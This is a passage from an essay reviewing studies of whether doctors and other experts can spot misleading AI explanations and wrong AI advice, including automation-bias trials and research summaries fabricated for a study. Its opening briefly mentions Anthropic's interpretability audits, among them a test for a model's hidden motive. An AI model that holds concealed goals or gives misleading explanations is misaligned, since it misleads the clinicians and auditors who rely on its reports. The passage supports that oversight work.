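So far, the users have been AI researchers and other AI systems. Anthropic's staff used natural language autoencoders in safety audits before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 mistook some English-speaking users for Russian speakers, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor in the hidden-motive test, and language models also did most of the reading and judging in the later studies.

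There appears to be no published study in which doctors, fraud analysts or other domain experts used an activation verbaliser to inspect a model from their own field. They would have more trouble checking its descriptions than Anthropic's researchers do. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them by independent methods, and its researchers could do this by altering activations or searching the training data. A doctor could compare a description with the patient's record, as she could with any written reason. But if it said that the model had discounted a blood test, then to check that claim she would need someone to change the test result and run the model again.

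## Does expertise protect against a convincing explanation?

If a doctor reads that a model discounted a blood test, she can't see whether it did, but she can judge whether discounting the test would make medical sense. Her expertise may therefore help her reject false explanations that clash with her training, but it may also lead her to accept false ones that fit what she already believes.

### Doctors, students and butterflies

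Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend a series of image classifiers. Each classifier came with an example image and a two-part explanation that contained no prose. A heat map marked either the part of the image that matters for the task or an irrelevant part. A score near 0 or near 1 was meant to show how faithfully the map reflected the model. The researchers drew the maps and invented the scores, and they told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

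In one task, the classifiers distinguished pneumonia from pneumothorax on chest X-rays, which doctors know how to do and students generally don't. For another task, the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females. The table shows how much the average recommendation rose, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

| Change in the explanation | Doctors, X-rays | Students, X-rays | Taught students, butterflies | Untaught doctors, butterflies |
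|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map marks the relevant part, score high | 1.81 | 0.23 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| Map marks the relevant part, score low | 1.11 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Score rises, map marks the relevant part | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Score rises, map marks an irrelevant part | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

People who knew the task trusted models more when the heat maps agreed with their knowledge, and all four differences were significant. Han and colleagues conclude that lay people based their trust on faithfulness instead, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only one of the four relevant differences was significant (0.80, for doctors looking at butterflies), and students looking at X-rays barely responded to anything.

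The doctors were right to care where the map pointed when the faithfulness score was high, because a faithful map that marks an irrelevant part of the lung is a good reason to reject a model. A low score meant that the map misrepresented the model and revealed almost nothing about how it worked, but doctors mistakenly still rated the model 1.11 points higher if the map marked the right place (second row). One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

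After a short lesson teaching them that male monarch butterflies have black spots on their hindwings, students judged the models much as doctors did with X-rays. Knowing what to look for, even without medical training, seems to draw attention away from whether the explanation is faithful. In practice, doctors rarely get a faithfulness score at all.

### Unfamiliar reasons and familiar ones

Suppose a model uses a pattern in blood results that no textbook mentions to predict correctly which patients will deteriorate. A doctor who trusts only familiar reasons will reject the prediction, and the patient may lose treatment she needed. Now suppose another model predicts pneumonia and gives as the reason an opacity that is actually collapsed lung tissue. The same doctor may accept this prediction, as clinicians tended to in the misleading cases that Kayser and colleagues identified.

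Doctors will often be right to distrust unfamiliar reasons, although they will miss some discoveries by rejecting them. Most of the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in models of stroke did not hold in later patients, and acting on the pneumonia project's rule about asthma would have been dangerous.

Wrong answers are harder to catch when the reasons given for them are familiar, because nothing about those reasons prompts a doctor to check. Written explanations are especially likely to be familiar, since many systems learn to write them from experts' own reports.

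### Birders and wrong descriptions

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) studied how experts handle flawed written explanations. They recruited 136 people with some interest in birds or nature and used a test of six species to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each person identified 12 birds alone, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and could change their answer. The AI was right about six of the birds.

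Sixty-nine participants saw written explanations describing features such as a yellow belly or a grey head. Half of the descriptions were "correct", meaning they matched the species the AI had named. If the AI named the wrong species, a "correct" description might not match the bird in the photograph. The ratings by Kayser and colleagues instead measured whether an explanation was true of the X-ray.

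With written explanations, experts' scores rose from 48% to 57%, while non-experts' scores rose from 6% to 46%. Someone who copied every answer from the AI would have scored 50%, so the non-experts did about as well as if they had copied nearly everything. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. But the non-experts had only about 21 right answers in total before they saw any advice, so wrong advice could overturn very few.

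Whether the descriptions were correct made surprisingly little difference. Experts kept their right answers nine percentage points more often when the text accurately described the species the AI had wrongly named, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.41). Perhaps an accurate description of the wrong bird made the mismatch easier to see. Non-experts accepted right advice only three points more often with correct text (p = 0.68). Confident or hedged wording, such as "definitely" or "might be", had no significant effect on either group.

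The other participants saw three photographs of similar birds instead of text, and here the experts were easier to mislead. When the AI was wrong and all three photographs showed the species it had named, experts kept only 29% of their right answers. They kept 57% when the photographs did not match the AI's wrong answer. Consistent evidence for a wrong answer seems to have persuaded experts who had first answered correctly. But part of the gap arose because the photographs apparently showed the right species in about 60% of the mismatched cases, and so supported the experts' own answers.

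Morrison and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation. Their experiment compared experts with non-experts, and correct explanations with incorrect ones, but it can't show whether adding text made either group more likely to follow wrong advice.

### How people decide to overrule an AI

Accuracy figures don't show what the experts were thinking when they rejected an answer. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while they used AI predictions. The two tasks, predicting a person's income and classifying short biographies, required no special expertise.

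Participants overruled the AI for three reasons. Some already had a strong view of the answer, and the AI's answer differed from it. Some had a view of which features should matter and found that the explanation relied on different ones. The rest suspected that the AI was unreliable for this kind of case, given what they believed about the limits of such systems. These intuitions can come from knowledge, experience or habit, so they can be wrong. Someone who is sure that job titles determine income may reject a good prediction that depends mostly on hours worked.

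The type of explanation affected how well people could use what they knew. Scores for each feature did not improve people's decisions and led them to follow more wrong predictions. Other explanations showed two similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. With these, people followed fewer wrong predictions and did better than either they or the AI did alone. Seeing the AI fail on a similar case gives people a direct reason to doubt its prediction, and they can also learn about the task from the true answers. Chen and colleagues think examples interfered less with the way people naturally form a view.

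Participants in this study over-relied on the AI when they saw feature scores, even though 73% of them had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts in them. The researchers also found no significant effect of participants' backgrounds. This suggests that technical knowledge offers limited protection, but the study was small and designed mainly to observe people's reasoning.

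### Radiologists and emergency doctors

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients with the help of written advice, which was wrong for two of the patients. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors saw it labelled as coming from an AI. The advice did not explain how the adviser had reached the diagnosis.

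Radiologists were better than the other doctors at recognising bad advice. They rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI. But the accuracy of both groups' diagnoses depended on the advice to a similar extent. Radiologists were about 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, compared with about 38% for the other doctors. The AI label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy.

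| Response to the two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |
| Made the wrong diagnosis both times | 28% | 42% |

More radiologists than other doctors resisted the wrong advice, but as many radiologists failed both times as succeeded both times. The experiment had no group without advice, so the doctors might have made some of the wrong diagnoses anyway.

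*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same two kinds of doctor, tested explanations only as marks on the X-ray. The marks raised the accuracy of internal and emergency doctors by 5.7% (p = 0.042) and that of radiologists by 3.4% (p = 0.12). With marks, the first group did about as well as the radiologists. The two gains are close, and the researchers did not report a test of the difference between them, so it is unclear whether explanations help people with less task skill more. All the advice was correct, so a doctor who believed all of it would have done very well.

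Seniority does not remove the problem either. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors classified deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports, with and without help from a language model. With DeepSeek-R1, the junior doctors' most common error fell from 88 cases to 21. But 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) changed from right to wrong, and senior doctors showed a similar pattern. Most of these mistakes involved borderline categories, often with ambiguous reports, where even experienced doctors have the least reason to be sure of their own answers.

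Doctors also can't rely on feeling doubtful when they are wrong. The doctors in the 2021 experiment were less confident when their diagnoses were wrong. But in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot from the same year, the share of skin lesions that general practitioners diagnosed correctly fell by 24 percentage points after wrong AI advice, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points.

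*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of Xu and colleagues' study by the lead author's university department, Columbia DBMI, makes clinical experience look more protective. It reports that medical students deferred more to wrong advice than primary care doctors did. Xu's explanation is that experts can compare a written reason with what they know, while for less experienced people "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them." This is plausible, but the doctors' steady accuracy is weak support for it, because they had few right answers to begin with and wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

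### Sixty patients with an invented disease

Doctors can also learn that an AI is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians this opportunity in two experiments, with 105 and 118 participants. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and the AI gave no reasons for them.

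In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, the treatment was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient.

| Experiment and label | Patients treated | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
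| Useful treatment, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Useful treatment, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless treatment, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless treatment, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the AI's labels produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would have recovered. A physician who compared these totals would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she had to compare recoveries only among the patients she had treated, or treat both groups equally often.

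The physicians' belief in the labels is partly defensible. Someone who has treated 27 patients of one kind and 17 of another can't rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points between the two groups, and the physicians had no reason to think the AI was untested. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible, because doctors learn to follow established protocols and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease.

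The physicians' belief in the useless treatment is much harder to defend. Across both labels, the average physician treated about 35 patients, left 25 untreated and could expect about the same recovery rate in both groups. These groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but they don't justify ratings of 68 and 47. Many patients recovered after treatment, and the physicians apparently credited the treatment without giving enough weight to how many untreated patients also recovered.

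Members of the public had behaved in much the same way in an earlier version of these experiments. The physicians could hardly use their clinical knowledge, because the disease was fictional and the screen showed only a label and an outcome. With real patients, they would also have had symptoms and histories to compare with the AI's labels. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of its reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the treatment.

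### False claims in polished text

Doctors increasingly read AI-written text other than explanations of a model's decisions. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in which 20 emergency and trauma doctors from four German hospitals read summaries of medical research written by GPT-5. Half of the summaries made accurate claims, and the rest made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations.

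The doctors said they would act on 31 of 40 accurate summaries (78%) and 23 of 40 false ones (58%). They may have been somewhat able to tell the two apart, but with so few judgements the gap could be due to chance. They rated accurate and false summaries similarly for accuracy, precision and structure, but rated the summaries they would act on higher on all three.

Yesil concludes that polished writing misled the doctors. The study can't show this, because the false and accurate summaries were equally polished and nobody read badly written versions for comparison. The doctors also had only the summary to judge. Even an excellent doctor may be unable to detect a false claim that fits what they know if the supporting data aren't available.

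*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes another trial, in which doctors could check a language model's drafts against patients' records. Researchers at a children's emergency department compared 58 discharge documents drafted by the model with 59 prepared in the usual way. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. None of the discrepancies left in the doctors' versions was rated as seriously consequential.

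An emergency doctor presumably knows what the usual abbreviations mean, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain why 16 of them were missed. An unsupported statement may stand out because it adds something the doctor doesn't remember about the child. A wrong expansion looks like routine typing, so she may not think to compare it with the original. If so, doctors can have the knowledge to catch an error and still not apply it, particularly when the text reads as they expect.

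### Three meanings of "expert"

Few of these studies tested whether experts can see through an explanation of an AI's answer:

| Study | What the AI's output included | Was any of it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Heat map and faithfulness score | Some explanations were unfaithful |
| Morrison and colleagues | Answer with a written description or photographs | Half of the answers and half of the explanations |
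| Chen and colleagues | Prediction with feature scores or similar cases | Some predictions |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | Written advice without an explanation | Two of eight cases |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | Written advice with or without marks on the X-ray | None |
| Vinas and colleagues | Labels without an explanation | All the labels were uninformative |
| Fabricated summaries | Research summaries | Half |
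| Discharge documents | Draft documents | Some statements and abbreviations |

Only Morrison and colleagues gave skilled people written reasons for an AI's answers, and those people were birders. The studies also use "expert" for people with different kinds of knowledge. A doctor may know the **domain** well enough to tell whether a reason makes medical sense. She may be skilled enough at the **exact task** that she would usually have reached the right answer without help. Or she may know **how models fail**, for instance by using a patient's age as a shortcut. These three kinds of knowledge roughly correspond to the three ways Chen and colleagues saw people overrule an AI.

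Skill at the task itself has the best evidence of being protective. Radiologists and emergency doctors both know medicine, but more of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice. The expert birders kept more of their right answers than the non-experts did. This makes sense, because someone who has already identified the bird can compare the AI's answer with their own. Doctors with domain knowledge but without task skill have less to compare it with. The primary care doctors, for example, could rarely name the right skin disease without AI.

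Domain knowledge also makes a familiar reason persuasive, as the heat maps showed. It helps most when the stated reason is medically absurd, such as that thin bones are a sign of pneumonia. But to work out why a model responded to the bones, a doctor also needs to know that models learn shortcuts.

Someone can know a lot about models and still lack the other two kinds of expertise. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' census exercise could build models, but most missed the spike at age 38. Teaching doctors how models fail might work better, since they could combine this with what they know about patients.

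*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of doctors who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three cases. The trial can show how much wrong advice harms trained doctors, but not whether the training reduced the harm, because every doctor had taken it. To test that, researchers would need to give untrained doctors the same flawed advice, and to support some of the errors with reasons a good doctor would expect to hear.
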